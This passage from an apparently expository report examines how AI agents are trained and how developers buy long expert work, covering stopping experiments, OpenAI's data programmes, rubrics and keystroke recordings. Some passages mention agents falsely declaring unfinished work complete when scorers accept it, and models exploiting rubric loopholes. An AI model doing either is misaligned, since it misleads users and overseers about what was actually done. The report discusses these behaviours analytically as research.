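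Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the new tool, so the researchers changed its harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. The new harness detected patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then gave the model a reminder to consider what work was still possible and a partly completed request for help. On a separate set of tasks with the same kind of barrier, the model asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. A script removed the fault whenever the model asked for help, and the model eventually solved 21.8% of blocked tasks, up from 7.6%. Its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

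### Training an agent to stop

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tried to change when agents stop on tasks they can solve. They ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the model's own tests passed during 60% of runs. In those runs, it then ran 18 more commands on average, which made up 42% of the runs' cost, but 80–87% of the time it submitted the patch it already had.

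One possible rule is to stop once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. To see what such a rule costs in quality, Yang and colleagues broke down the change in the success rate as

ΔQ = −r × u × δ,

where r is the share of runs in which the rule applies, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ is the average net benefit of those changes. A δ of 0.08 means that for every 100 patches changed later, repairs would have outnumbered breakages by 8.

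For Qwen3.6-27B, δ was similar in both harnesses, at 0.07 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.08 in SWE-agent. But the agent would have changed its patch later in only 10% of stopped runs in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 40% in SWE-agent. Stopping early therefore lowered its success rate by 0.3 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 in SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so the same stopping rule raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

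Changing the instructions in mini-SWE-agent was much less effective than the rule. Telling the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4%. When the researchers asked it at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own earlier runs. In 215 examples, the tests had just passed for the second time on the same patch, and the next action was to submit. In another 896, taken from earlier points, the agent kept working. The trained agent had to decide when to stop without an outside rule.

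Across six training runs with different random seeds, the trained agent cost an average of 30.0% less on 256 other tasks. Its success rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, with results ranging from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.2-point gain depending on the seed. The researchers had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss, and they could not establish that the true loss was smaller. With Qwen3.8-27B, the same method cut cost by 43.2% and raised the success rate by 0.2 points. With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, it cut cost by 56.9% but lowered the success rate by 3.2 points.

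The control experiments are more relevant to short examples. Fine-tuning on the same runs without the stopping examples raised the cost by 9%. When the submission was moved to random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. In another control, the stopping time came from a different run, so the submission came at a plausible time but did not follow a passing test. This lowered the success rate by 14.6 percentage points.

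A few hundred examples can therefore change when an agent stops, and badly chosen ones can teach it to quit too soon. This makes the claim about short training tasks more believable. However, the agents in the random examples submitted work at arbitrary moments, whereas a well-made short example ends because the work is done. An agent trained on many short, properly finished tasks might learn to submit after its tests pass, which would also help it on long tasks.

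*AgentCPM-Report* (2026), which trained a small model to write research reports, found that the larger models supplying the examples either kept expanding a report indefinitely or stopped arbitrarily. The researchers made the larger model expand each report too far, picked the stopping point by comparing the quality of the drafts, and changed the next action in the record to "terminate". A buyer of human examples could have a similar problem if writers stopped because time ran out rather than because the work was finished.

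### Rewards, checking and memory

Reinforcement learning could explain overrunning even if short examples play no part. If an agent gets a reward only when its final patch passes the tests, and extra steps aren't penalized, it should keep working as long as its later changes repair more patches than they break. Later changes did repair more than they broke for most of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested. A blocked agent has even less reason to stop, because giving up brings no reward and another attempt might succeed. DeepSeek-R1's tendency to recheck correct answers may have a similar cause.

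The same reward should discourage stopping too early, because an unfinished library fails its tests. An agent could learn to make false claims if the scorer accepted them, for example if a judge model read only the agent's final report or if the tests covered only part of the task. Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training for completion, but they ran already trained models and did not vary their training. This explanation is plausible for late stopping but has little direct evidence for early stopping.

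Poor self-checking can explain both problems. An agent that can't tell whether its patch is correct will sometimes submit a broken one and sometimes keep testing a good one. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where the agent's own tests had passed, so the agent was sometimes right to hesitate before submitting. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that the Qwen thinking model may skip tests because its reasoning has convinced it that the code works. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the model ran far fewer commands than most of the others and never used the planning tool that the other models used to track unfinished work. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B averaged 213 turns, three times as many as the thinking model, and passed slightly more of the tests.

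Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when the researchers showed it all the tests in advance. Its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of fully correct libraries rose from 3 to 18. Part of that gain probably came from details in the tests that the specification had left unclear. Still, 86 of the 104 libraries failed at least one test that the agent could have run itself. A harness could prevent some false claims of completion by rejecting them until every test passes. But this would not make the agent able to fix the failures, and it would work only where tests already exist.

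A limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, seems a weaker explanation for the early stops. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, about 180 turns produced roughly 90,000 tokens of history, or 500 per turn. At that rate, a 70-turn run would have about 35,000 tokens of history, plus the 18,800-token specification. Even with another 50,000 tokens of code, the total is about 104,000, while most of the models could take in around 256,000. This estimate is rough because a thinking model may use up more of that space with its reasoning. Context probably matters more later in a run, when an agent has to remember what it decided a hundred turns earlier.

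### Varying the length of the examples

Researchers could isolate the effect of example length by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on complete runs, each ending with a correct declaration that the task is finished. One copy would train on tasks that take about 10 steps and another on tasks that take about 200, with the same kind of work, source of examples and total amount of text. The first copy would see about 20 times as many endings as the second. To control for this, a third copy should train on only as many short tasks as there are long ones.

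All three copies would then attempt new short and long tasks while the researchers saved the work after every step, as Cim and colleagues did. The copies trained on short tasks would have learned to stop at a typical length if they stopped near step 10 even on a 200-step task, but would have learned to recognise completion if they worked until the task was done.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) came closest to this experiment in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-8B on 59,407 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V3.2 completed tasks by typing commands, cutting the trajectories off at a different maximum length for each copy. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench.

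| Maximum length in training | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,192 tokens | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,288 tokens | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,384 tokens | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that training on the shortest examples made the agent stop too early and training on the longest made it persist too long. Results on some individual tasks support this. When the agent had to repair an old Fortran program whose build always fails at first, the copy trained on the shortest examples succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the copy trained on the longest succeeded in seven. On a web-scraping task, the first copy saw the bug but sometimes dismissed it as acceptable. The second often produced a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

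The lengths of the runs fit this account less well. If short examples taught a model to stop early, the copy trained on them should have had the shortest runs. But among successful attempts, the shortest runs came from the 12,288-token copy, which averaged 10.8 rounds of commands. On a text-editing task, the copy with the shortest examples averaged 28 rounds, compared with 13 for the next copy and 23 for the one with the longest examples. These averages are hard to compare because the copies solved different mixtures of tasks. We also can't tell from the length of successful runs how often a copy wrongly declared a failed task finished.

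Cutting a trajectory also differs from using a short task, because a cut trajectory loses its ending. About two-thirds of the trajectories ran past 8,192 tokens, so the first two copies were trained on the beginnings of those tasks but not the endings. Their only examples of finishing came from shorter runs, which may have taught them to stop early. But their training also left out the later stages, where DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered from errors. The experiment can't separate these two effects from each other or from the amount of training text, which grew with the maximum length.

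The apparent harm from the longest examples may partly reflect the order of training. Dang and colleagues first trained a copy on trajectories cut at 8,192 tokens, then continued with all the suitable ones up to 16,384. This copy succeeded in 123 attempts instead of 110, but it also got extra passes through the data, so the order may not explain the whole gain. Keeping only the three-quarters of continuations that were most predictable to the partly trained model raised the total to 126.

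Another experiment held the tasks constant and varied the length of the solution. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt about 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then compared training on the shortest successful attempt at each task with training on the longest. The longest attempts contained more errors and recoveries, which might have taught the new model to handle failure, but training on them produced a worse agent. However, their extra length came from wrong turns on a short route, so the result is weak evidence about the value of examples from tasks that need 200 steps.

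Models wrote the trajectories in both experiments, and neither experiment varied how long a person had worked. Someone who spends three days on a program might leave a better record of how to tell when it is finished, including the times they thought it was done and found out the next morning that it wasn't.

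## OpenAI's purchase of expert work that takes hours or a week

OpenAI's labellers once spent ten minutes at a time on pieces of novels, but the company has since paid for much longer work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, journalists described three programmes in which it sought material from bankers, pharmacists, farm managers and other professionals. Much of this material was based on work that takes hours or days. As far as the reports show, OpenAI mostly bought requests and deliverables. A deliverable is the finished product of a task, such as a report or spreadsheet, without the steps that led to it.

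### One financial model a week

Project Mercury was the first of the three to become public. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were working on it for $150 an hour. They built financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's sales, cash and debt so that a client can decide, for example, what to pay for the company. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling.

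Each contractor was to submit one financial model a week. The contractor wrote a request in simple terms, then built the spreadsheet in Excel, following the industry's formatting conventions down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. A reviewer commented on it, and the contractor had to fix any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

"One a week" describes how often a contractor delivers a spreadsheet, and the hours each one takes are unknown. A spreadsheet would cost $1,500 in wages if it took ten hours and $6,000 if it took forty. A hundred contractors delivering one a week for a year would produce about 5,200 spreadsheets, for between $8 million and $31 million in wages. InstructGPT's training set had more than twice as many demonstrations, but most were very short.

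The review is the most interesting part because short paid tasks rarely include revision. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg's report, wrote that the reviewers' feedback goes directly into OpenAI's training data, but the version of the report that Fortune carried doesn't include that claim. If contractors fix the problems before OpenAI receives the work, it may receive only the corrected version. Work at a bank would also go through many more rounds of revision. El Chmouri describes analysts who work 80 hours a week or more on live deals while their superiors ask them to change slides and then to change them again.

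### A draft, a comment and a correction

Suppose one of these contractors is working out what a client should pay for a packaging company with sales of $100 million. Sales grew 12% last year, so in the first draft the contractor assumes growth of 12% a year and forecasts sales of $176 million in year five. The reviewer points out that most of last year's growth came from buying a rival. The contractor lowers the rate to 5%, and the year-five forecast falls to $128 million. With those sales, the company couldn't repay the planned loan on time, so the contractor also reduces the loan and the price the client should offer.

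The final spreadsheet has 5% in one cell and no record that anyone considered 12%. What a model can learn from this week of work depends on how much of it the developer buys.

| Purchase | Contents in this example | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | The final spreadsheet | What a finished financial model looks like and how its formulas connect |
| Request and deliverable | The client's question and the final spreadsheet | To go from a question to a finished product |
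| Draft and final version | The 12% and 5% spreadsheets | Which of the two is better |
| Draft, comment and correction | The same, with the reviewer's remark about the rival | To revise after criticism, or to write the criticism |
| Rubric | A list of points that a good answer must meet | To meet those points, through repeated attempts |
| RL environment | The company's accounts and emails, a spreadsheet program, the request and a scoring method | To find the purchase of the rival without a reviewer's help |
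| Trajectory | Every file opened, formula entered and change made, in order | When to look something up, when to go back, and how to carry a correction through |

A request paired with the final spreadsheet is an ordinary demonstration, and a developer can use it directly for supervised fine-tuning. But it shows little about the order in which the analyst did the work. For example, a spreadsheet's first tab often holds a summary that the analyst filled in last.

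The draft and the correction form a preference pair of the kind that DPO uses. The two spreadsheets differ in growth rate, loan and price, and the pair by itself doesn't show which change forced the others, but the reviewer's comment does. A developer could train the model to write the correction from the draft and the comment, or to write the comment from the draft alone. The second skill matters more to an agent that works without a reviewer.

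The trajectory would also show how the contractor checked the comment, perhaps by finding the rival's sales in the annual report and subtracting them. Recording the contractor's screen and keystrokes could capture much of this, but El Chmouri does not describe any such recording in Mercury.

A developer may not need the contractor's steps. The model could attempt the same request many times while a scorer compared each result with the contractor's spreadsheet, much as DeepSeek compared R1-Zero's answers with an answer key. This depends on a reliable comparison, which is easier to make for a payroll calculation than for the price of a company, because two good analysts valuing the same company might defend growth rates of 4% and 6%.

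### Requests from more than 400 occupations

The second programme, Project Stagecraft, bought varied work on a much larger scale. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the data company Handshake AI runs it for OpenAI. A contractor told the outlet that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers had worked on the project and that pay started at $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* gives rates of up to $500 for experts on the project, but Business Insider found that figure in listings on Handshake's website that were not explicitly linked to OpenAI.

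A list of occupations sent to the contractors had 439 rows, including commercial pilots, pharmacists, soil scientists and sculptors. If the contractors had been spread evenly, each row would have had only seven to nine people. The project covered "knowledge work, not manual labor", so a pilot could presumably contribute a flight plan.

Contractors invented a persona, such as a nurse practitioner, and gave it a context, goals and reference material. They also specified a deliverable, such as a ten-page review of the medical literature on one disease, and every step in producing it had to be digital. In one example, the user works for a theatre that hires local musicians for touring Broadway shows. The user provides an excerpt from the musicians' union agreement and asks for a spreadsheet that the person who hires the musicians can use to submit the weekly payroll.

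Contractors were told to write as they would to a colleague, and not to add detail just because an AI might "need" it. That should make the requests more realistic than most test questions, and sometimes more ambiguous. In the theatre example, the user doesn't say what to do if the excerpt omits a rule for late rehearsals. A colleague could ask about this, but Business Insider doesn't mention any later exchange in which the model could.

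Stagecraft clearly bought requests, along with reference files and descriptions of what the answer should be. It is less clear whether contractors also had to produce the deliverable. Handshake reviewed each submission twice, once with an expert in the field, and OpenAI reviewed it a third time. If contractors supplied only the request, they could have written an eight-hour task in an hour, which would make long tasks cheaper to buy. Training would then require another source of good answers, such as the model's own attempts scored with a rubric.

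A Handshake guide says the data would help "evaluate the model's capabilities", while the company's project manual says the work "directly shapes how models understand real professional tasks". Both could be true if OpenAI used some tasks for testing and others for training.

### Old work with its original request

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors for work they had already done in past or current jobs (summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*). OpenAI wanted "long-term or complex work (hours or days+)". Each upload paired the original request, such as a manager's instruction, with the file the contractor had produced in response, which could be a document, spreadsheet, presentation, image or code repository.

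The people who did this work weren't doing it for a data buyer who was timing them. An analyst might have spent three weeks on the packaging company and changed the growth rate after thinking about it over a weekend and hearing a colleague's objection. The final file is better as a result, but it usually contains no record of those steps. Code repositories are a partial exception, because many store earlier versions.

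The best evidence here is the internal OpenAI document that Outlook Business quotes, which gives the purpose as evaluation, "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks", although the headline says "train". *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes the uploads as a test.

A test task is useful only while the model hasn't learned the answer, so training on the uploads used as tests would spoil OpenAI's measurements. Those uploads can still influence what the model learns, even if it never imitates them. If a model did badly on union payrolls, for example, OpenAI could buy payroll tasks from other people and train on those.

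### GDPval

OpenAI had already built a similar test, GDPval. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in sectors that each make up more than 5% of the economy. OpenAI created the tasks with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. Many take a person several hours. The tasks include filing a tax return for an invented person, preparing slides as an adviser to a resort, and cutting commercials from stock footage.

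The model gets a request and supporting files and returns a deliverable. Experts then compare its work with a human expert's and pick the better one or call a tie. In January 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.2, won or tied about 71% of these comparisons.

Counting ties this way inflates both sides' scores. If two equally good workers tied in a fifth of comparisons, each would score 60%. The score also applies only to long tasks in which the request is complete at the start and nobody comments on a draft. In the packaging example, GDPval's graders would see either 12% or 5% in the spreadsheet. They would not find out whether a model that wrote 12% could have fixed the rest of the spreadsheet once someone mentioned the rival.

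Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, add that the tasks tend to be unusually specific digital work. They also note that experts in OpenAI's study worked faster and more cheaply with a model's help, and they take this as evidence that models assist professionals more than they replace them.

### Ten hours on a marking scheme

Much of the expert time that developers buy now goes into writing rubrics. Developers pay lawyers, for example, to write down what a good legal brief must contain. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature from The Verge, says developers turned to rubrics partly because preference labels taught models to sound expert without making them reliable.

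One of OpenAI's medical tests has nearly 50,000 grading criteria. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, for example, the model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

For the packaging company, a rubric might look like this:

- **Growth (4 points).** The forecast excludes the sales that came with the rival.
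- **Loan (3 points).** The company always has enough cash for its repayments.
- **Accounts (2 points).** The balance sheet balances.
- **Format (1 point).** Percentages are in italics.

The reward is the points earned divided by ten. The first draft gets 6 points because it fails only on growth. A version that corrects the growth rate but forgets the loan gets 7, and the final version gets 10. A pass-or-fail test would give the first two versions zero, so a model trained with DeepSeek's method would learn nothing from them. Partial marks let a model improve on tasks it never gets completely right.

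The rubric also awards the same 4 points whether a model bases its 5% growth rate on the accounts or picks it because it is a common guess. An expert can add a criterion that requires the source of the growth rate, and then another for the next loophole. People who write rubrics told The Verge that they often spend 10 hours or more refining a single one, and closing such loopholes may be part of the reason.

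People in the data industry told The Verge that developers buy tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. If each rubric took ten hours, 100,000 of them would require a million hours of expert work, which would cost about $85 million at the average hourly rate that Mercor reports paying. So developers buy long human work in bulk, but the experts spend those hours describing a good result, and their rubrics don't include a demonstration of someone producing it.

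Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI developer Cohere, doubts that such lists can capture professional judgement. She told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single reward and deals badly with conflicting values. In the packaging rubric, someone had to decide that an error in growth is four times as serious as missing italics, but a banker whose client cares mainly about the loan would use different weights.

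### Hours of work and no notice

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, March 2026), the English original of the Chinese account by 科技迷M, describes the workers' side of this. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote requests, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours. She enjoyed the work and said it was "like having a real job". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find requests that the model failed at, in the same amount of time.

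Some commissions were much longer. Mercor offered one television writer the chance to write an entire science-fiction screenplay for a major AI company. Teams that built fictional companies for RL environments had their own email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and one worker described several 16-hour days of producing documents. Their slide decks, forecasts and meeting notes look like the by-products of a long project, but a team that invents a company's history in a few days never has to deal with the consequences of a decision it made months earlier.

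According to Dzieza, the sudden stops come from how developers buy data. A developer might find that its model is weak in chemistry and order data from chemists. Once it has a batch, the work stops while the developer tests the effect on the model. It may then want slightly different data, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If new instructions make each task slower, the data company's price estimate is too low, so the company cuts pay or asks people to hurry.

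This makes sense for a buyer that wants to learn quickly what works, but it is a poor way to obtain month-long projects, because a worker who may lose access within days can't plan to revisit earlier assumptions. Kourabi and Patel say that expert contracts typically last at least three months, so Katya's experience may not represent the most specialised work.

Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform where mathematicians write questions that defeat a model. The platform advertises $50 an hour for this work, but half of the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's questions, which pay $25 an hour. If the model solves a question quickly, the person who wrote it gets nothing, even after an hour's work. Reboot calls the resulting "transcript of trial and error" critical to training, though much of this trial and error is a search for a hard question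 rather than for a proof.

### Steps recorded from the model

Developers collect trajectories on a large scale, but many of these come from models. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A developer pays for a copy once and can reuse it for later models. Developers also feed records of earlier runs back into training, including mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final refinement. A few hundred sites would cost several million dollars and could produce trajectories for as long as the developer ran agents in them.

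These records include a model's mistakes and how it corrected them, which may be exactly the training data the next model needs. But they can't show how an experienced banker would have recognised the problem with 12% growth unless a model has already learned to recognise it.

Environments can also supply some of the interruptions that finished work leaves out. Kourabi and Patel give the example of a coding task in which the agent gets a Slack message halfway through, asking it to change a feature. A banking environment could send the reviewer's comment about the rival in the same way. The model would have to revise its own spreadsheet, and a rubric could check whether it remembered the loan.

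### The sellers' case

The companies that sell expert data argue that the web lacks a record of the process behind expert work. AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training* makes this argument most fully. It argues that a code repository shows the change that fixed a bug, but not the three hours of searching, the two explanations the engineer ruled out, or the colleague's message that revealed the cause. Similarly, medical records give the diagnosis but not the alternatives the doctor rejected.

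AfterQuery also argues that only experts can judge expert work. When OpenAI tried to train a model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT, the workers it had hired caught too few of them, so it had people insert bugs deliberately. In March 2026, the research organisation METR showed maintainers of software projects agent-written patches that had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons such as poor design or fragile assumptions.

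The sellers have a financial interest in this conclusion. AfterQuery makes its argument on a page that also announces that it has raised $30 million and passed $100 million in annualized revenue. Mechanize, another seller, says its goal is "the full automation of all work", and Kourabi and Patel report that it concentrates on software engineering tasks. AfterQuery argues that expert data is the bottleneck, citing the $500,000 salaries that Mechanize reportedly offers and the high valuations of other data companies. These salaries and valuations show that investors and developers expect the data to be useful, which is weaker evidence than a model that improved because of it.

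The argument about judging is the stronger of the two, because METR's result concerns work that had already passed a test. The argument about process is plausible, but AfterQuery's remedy doesn't quite match it. In its conclusion, AfterQuery credits recent progress to environments, rubrics and methods of checking, all of which an expert can build without recording any abandoned ideas. If these are what improves the models, developers may need experts to set and grade tasks much more than to demonstrate them, and the missing record of experts' work may matter less than AfterQuery suggests.

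AfterQuery also relies on DeepSeek's admission that R1 improved little at software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Better tests written by experts would help, but so would faster computers or more training time.

### Secrets in the files

The real work that contractors upload often belongs to someone else. OpenAI told them to remove personal details, confidential data and unpublished business information before uploading anything, and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for doing so. Lawyers quoted in the WIRED report warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgement about what is confidential. Cleaning may also miss information embedded in a file or obvious from its context, especially in code and structured data.

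The packaging spreadsheet would be hard to anonymize. Even without the company's name, its sales, its loan and the date it bought a rival might identify it to anyone in the industry. A hidden sheet might also name the client. If the contractor changes the numbers to disguise them, the growth rate may no longer fit the rest of the forecast.

The reviewer's comments and the emails about the price are likely to be the most sensitive material, and they also explain why 12% became 5%. A careful contractor would therefore remove what a buyer of trajectories wants. Invented tasks such as Stagecraft's avoid most of this problem, although Stagecraft exposed the personal email addresses of hundreds of contractors in a list of occupations that anyone with the link could open.

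### How long developers will keep buying

In a column for The Information, Palazzolo doubts that the data companies' boom will last, because they seem to have no durable advantage over one another. Individual researchers at some developers sign their own contracts, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new seller can grow quickly and lose the business just as fast. The Australian company Appen once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value has fallen by 97% since August 2020, according to The Verge.

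Experts could keep their work even if the companies that sell it to OpenAI decline. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to buy human data, which would cut out companies such as Mercor and Handshake but still require experts such as bankers. Models that write rubrics threaten experts' work more directly. Some companies are trying such models, though developers still mostly use rubrics written by people.

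Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if developers' hopes for general AI were right, the need for human data should fall as models improve. Spending has risen instead, and Kang, who has no obvious financial stake in the matter, expects high-quality data in each field to become the main limit on progress. Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which profits if developers keep needing such data, likewise says that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so developers must pay for each kind of work separately.

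One worker in Dzieza's feature, who had a master's degree in linguistics, saw demand for his speciality run out. He had written rubrics steadily for a year, but late in 2025 he found it harder to think of requests that the model would fail, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. If he was working the same hours, each rubric now cost at least three times as much. The project ended soon afterwards. A buyer in that position might learn more from a record of how a linguist spends an ordinary week than from another question meant to make the model fail.

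## Recording people as they write and use computers

A person's ordinary working week is hard to record because they have to agree to be watched. Two research projects have come close. One logged graduate students' keystrokes as they wrote papers, and the other recorded people using their own computers while saying what they were thinking. In 2026 Meta tried to record its own employees on a much larger scale, but suspended the programme about two months after announcing it.

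### Four months of keystrokes

*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed ten computer science students at an American university from November 2023 to February 2024. A browser extension logged their edits while they worked as usual in Overleaf, a website for preparing scientific documents. It recorded 61,504 edits from five papers, all of which appeared as preprints.

The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, so the record contains a lot of text that doesn't appear in the finished papers. It doesn't cover every author's writing. In four of the papers, only one of the three or four authors took part, and in the fifth, nine of 18 did.

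Annotators then gave each edit one of 15 labels for what the writer seemed to be trying to do.

| Group | Labels | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Generating ideas, organising ideas, planning sections | 9.7% |
| Implementation | Producing text, inserting objects such as figures, adding citations, cross-references and formatting commands | 65.0% |
| Revision | Fluency, coherence, clarity, structure, style, scientific accuracy, visual formatting | 25.4% |

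Producing text accounted for 57.4% of the edits and improving clarity for 11.5%. Corrections to numbers, equations and other evidence made up only 0.7%. These labels were inferred from the edits, and annotators agreed only moderately well on a sample of about 1,000, scoring 0.71 out of 1.

The students did not plan, draft and revise in that order. In 57% of their writing sessions they mixed three or more of the 15 intentions. They had about as many bursts of new writing in the last third of a project as in the first (227 and 221), while bursts of work on clarity rose from 43 to 99.

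### One sentence and its history

Suppose a transport researcher's published paper contains the sentence "During school terms, the new bus lane shortened the average journey by four minutes." A keystroke log, with labels like those in ScholaWrite, might show how she got there:

| Time | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 10:02 | Types "The new bus lane shortened the average journey by nine minutes." | Producing text |
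| 3 May, 10:05 | Adds a hidden note, "holidays??" | Generating ideas |
| 9 May, 16:40 | Changes "nine" to "four" | Scientific accuracy |
| 9 May, 16:41 | Adds "During school terms" | Clarity |
| 20 May, 11:15 | Moves the sentence from the abstract to the results | Structure |

The published sentence doesn't show that the researcher first believed the figure was nine, began to doubt it three minutes later, and took six days to correct it. A model trained on many recordings of such work might learn to recheck surprisingly large effects.

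But the log has a gap between 3 and 9 May. Perhaps she went back to her data and found that she had compared crowded roads in March with empty ones in August. She would have done that work in a spreadsheet or on paper, so the log contains the correction but not the work behind it. The log also doesn't show why she moved the sentence out of the abstract. She may have lost confidence in the result or just needed the space.

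Le and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss outlines made in other programs and ideas worked out away from the computer. They suggest adding screen recordings, spoken thoughts or diaries. The data also contain much less activity than "four months" implies. The bursts of work the paper lists for the first and last thirds of the projects total about 28 hours. Much of the rest of a research project is running experiments, reading and talking to colleagues, which the log does not record.

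### What models learned from the edits

Le and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 80% of the edits and tested them on the rest. In the first test, a model received the text before an edit and predicted the writer's next intention. The score is an average F1 across the 15 labels, with common labels counting for more.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.64 |
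| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | not fine-tuned |

Because 57% of all edits were labelled as producing text, a program that always guessed that label would score about 0.42, assuming the test edits had the same mix. GPT-5 did no better than this constant guess, and the fine-tuned Llama did much worse. BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller models, clearly beat it, so the text before an edit contains some information about what a writer will do next.

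In the second test, Llama received a passage and an intention and had to produce the edited passage. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between its output and the real edited passage from 0.64 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. But an average edit added or deleted only about three words, so a model that copied the passage unchanged would probably also score close to 1.

When GPT-5 attempted whole writing sessions, its text resembled the student's less if the session was longer or mixed more intentions. It did better at improving clarity and fluency than at planning or drafting. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that models do poorly at sustained writing. Part of the decline must have a simpler cause, since a student changes more text in an hour than in a minute, which gives a model's version more ways to differ.

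In the last test, Llama revised the abstracts of four award-winning papers 100 times each, choosing its own intention in every round. The fine-tuned version used about ten of the 15 intentions, compared with seven for the ordinary version, and it alternated between drafting and revising more, as the students did. But it carried out its chosen intention in only 16 rounds on average, compared with 38 for the ordinary version. All three human evaluators approved of the ordinary version's fluency, coherence and similarity to human writing, and none approved of the fine-tuned version's.

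Fine-tuning improved Llama's grasp of when writers switch activities but made its writing worse. An 8-billion-parameter model was perhaps never likely to learn good writing from ten students' half-typed sentences, and a larger model with more data might do better. So far, though, ScholaWrite is better evidence of how people write than of whether such records are useful for training.

### Edit histories from Wikipedia

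Researchers had tried training on revisions before. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) at Meta trained a model called PEER on Wikipedia's edit history, which includes old versions of articles and editors' comments on their changes. Given a passage and some background documents, PEER first wrote a short plan, such as "fix grammar errors", and then made the edit. It could then explain the change, and it repeated this cycle until the text needed no more changes.

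Schick and colleagues chose Wikipedia to train PEER because edit histories are hard to get from web crawls, which usually capture a page as it stands on one day. They removed vandalism, changes by automated accounts, and any edit that affected more than two paragraphs. The training data therefore contained small repairs but little of the reorganisation that a long article sometimes needs.

To cover text outside Wikipedia, Schick and colleagues trained a second model to undo edits. Starting from a finished document, it predicted each earlier version in turn until no text was left. They then trained PEER on these versions in forward order. They found that synthetic data like this made PEER substantially better at editing text outside Wikipedia.

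A model can learn useful editing from an invented history, even though the history doesn't record what the writer did. If the undoing model worked back from the sentence about the bus lane, it might produce a vaguer claim about shorter journeys, but it would have no way to recover the "nine" that the researcher had once written.

### Thinking aloud

A screen recording captures work done outside a text editor, and asking people to speak as they work adds some of their reasons. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used both to train UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers and phones by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the agent's developers began with tutorials and other public material, but there was too little of it, particularly for Chinese-language software. Much of it also listed actions without explaining them,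 and the developers believed that models trained on it copied the actions without learning the logic behind them.

They collected new recordings as follows:

1. They chose widely used websites and desktop programs and mapped out what people do with each. People and a language model then wrote tasks of varying difficulty, some of which involved several programs.
2. Annotators installed a recording tool on their own computers, where it ran in the background during normal use.
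3. The annotators said their thoughts aloud while they worked, and the system matched the audio to their actions on the screen.
4. Speech recognition transcribed the audio, and a language model rewrote the transcript as coherent reasoning.
5. The developers removed duplicates and checked that the recorded actions could be carried out. Two annotators reviewed the data.
6. A program varied the wording and "enriched" the reasoning before the data went into training.

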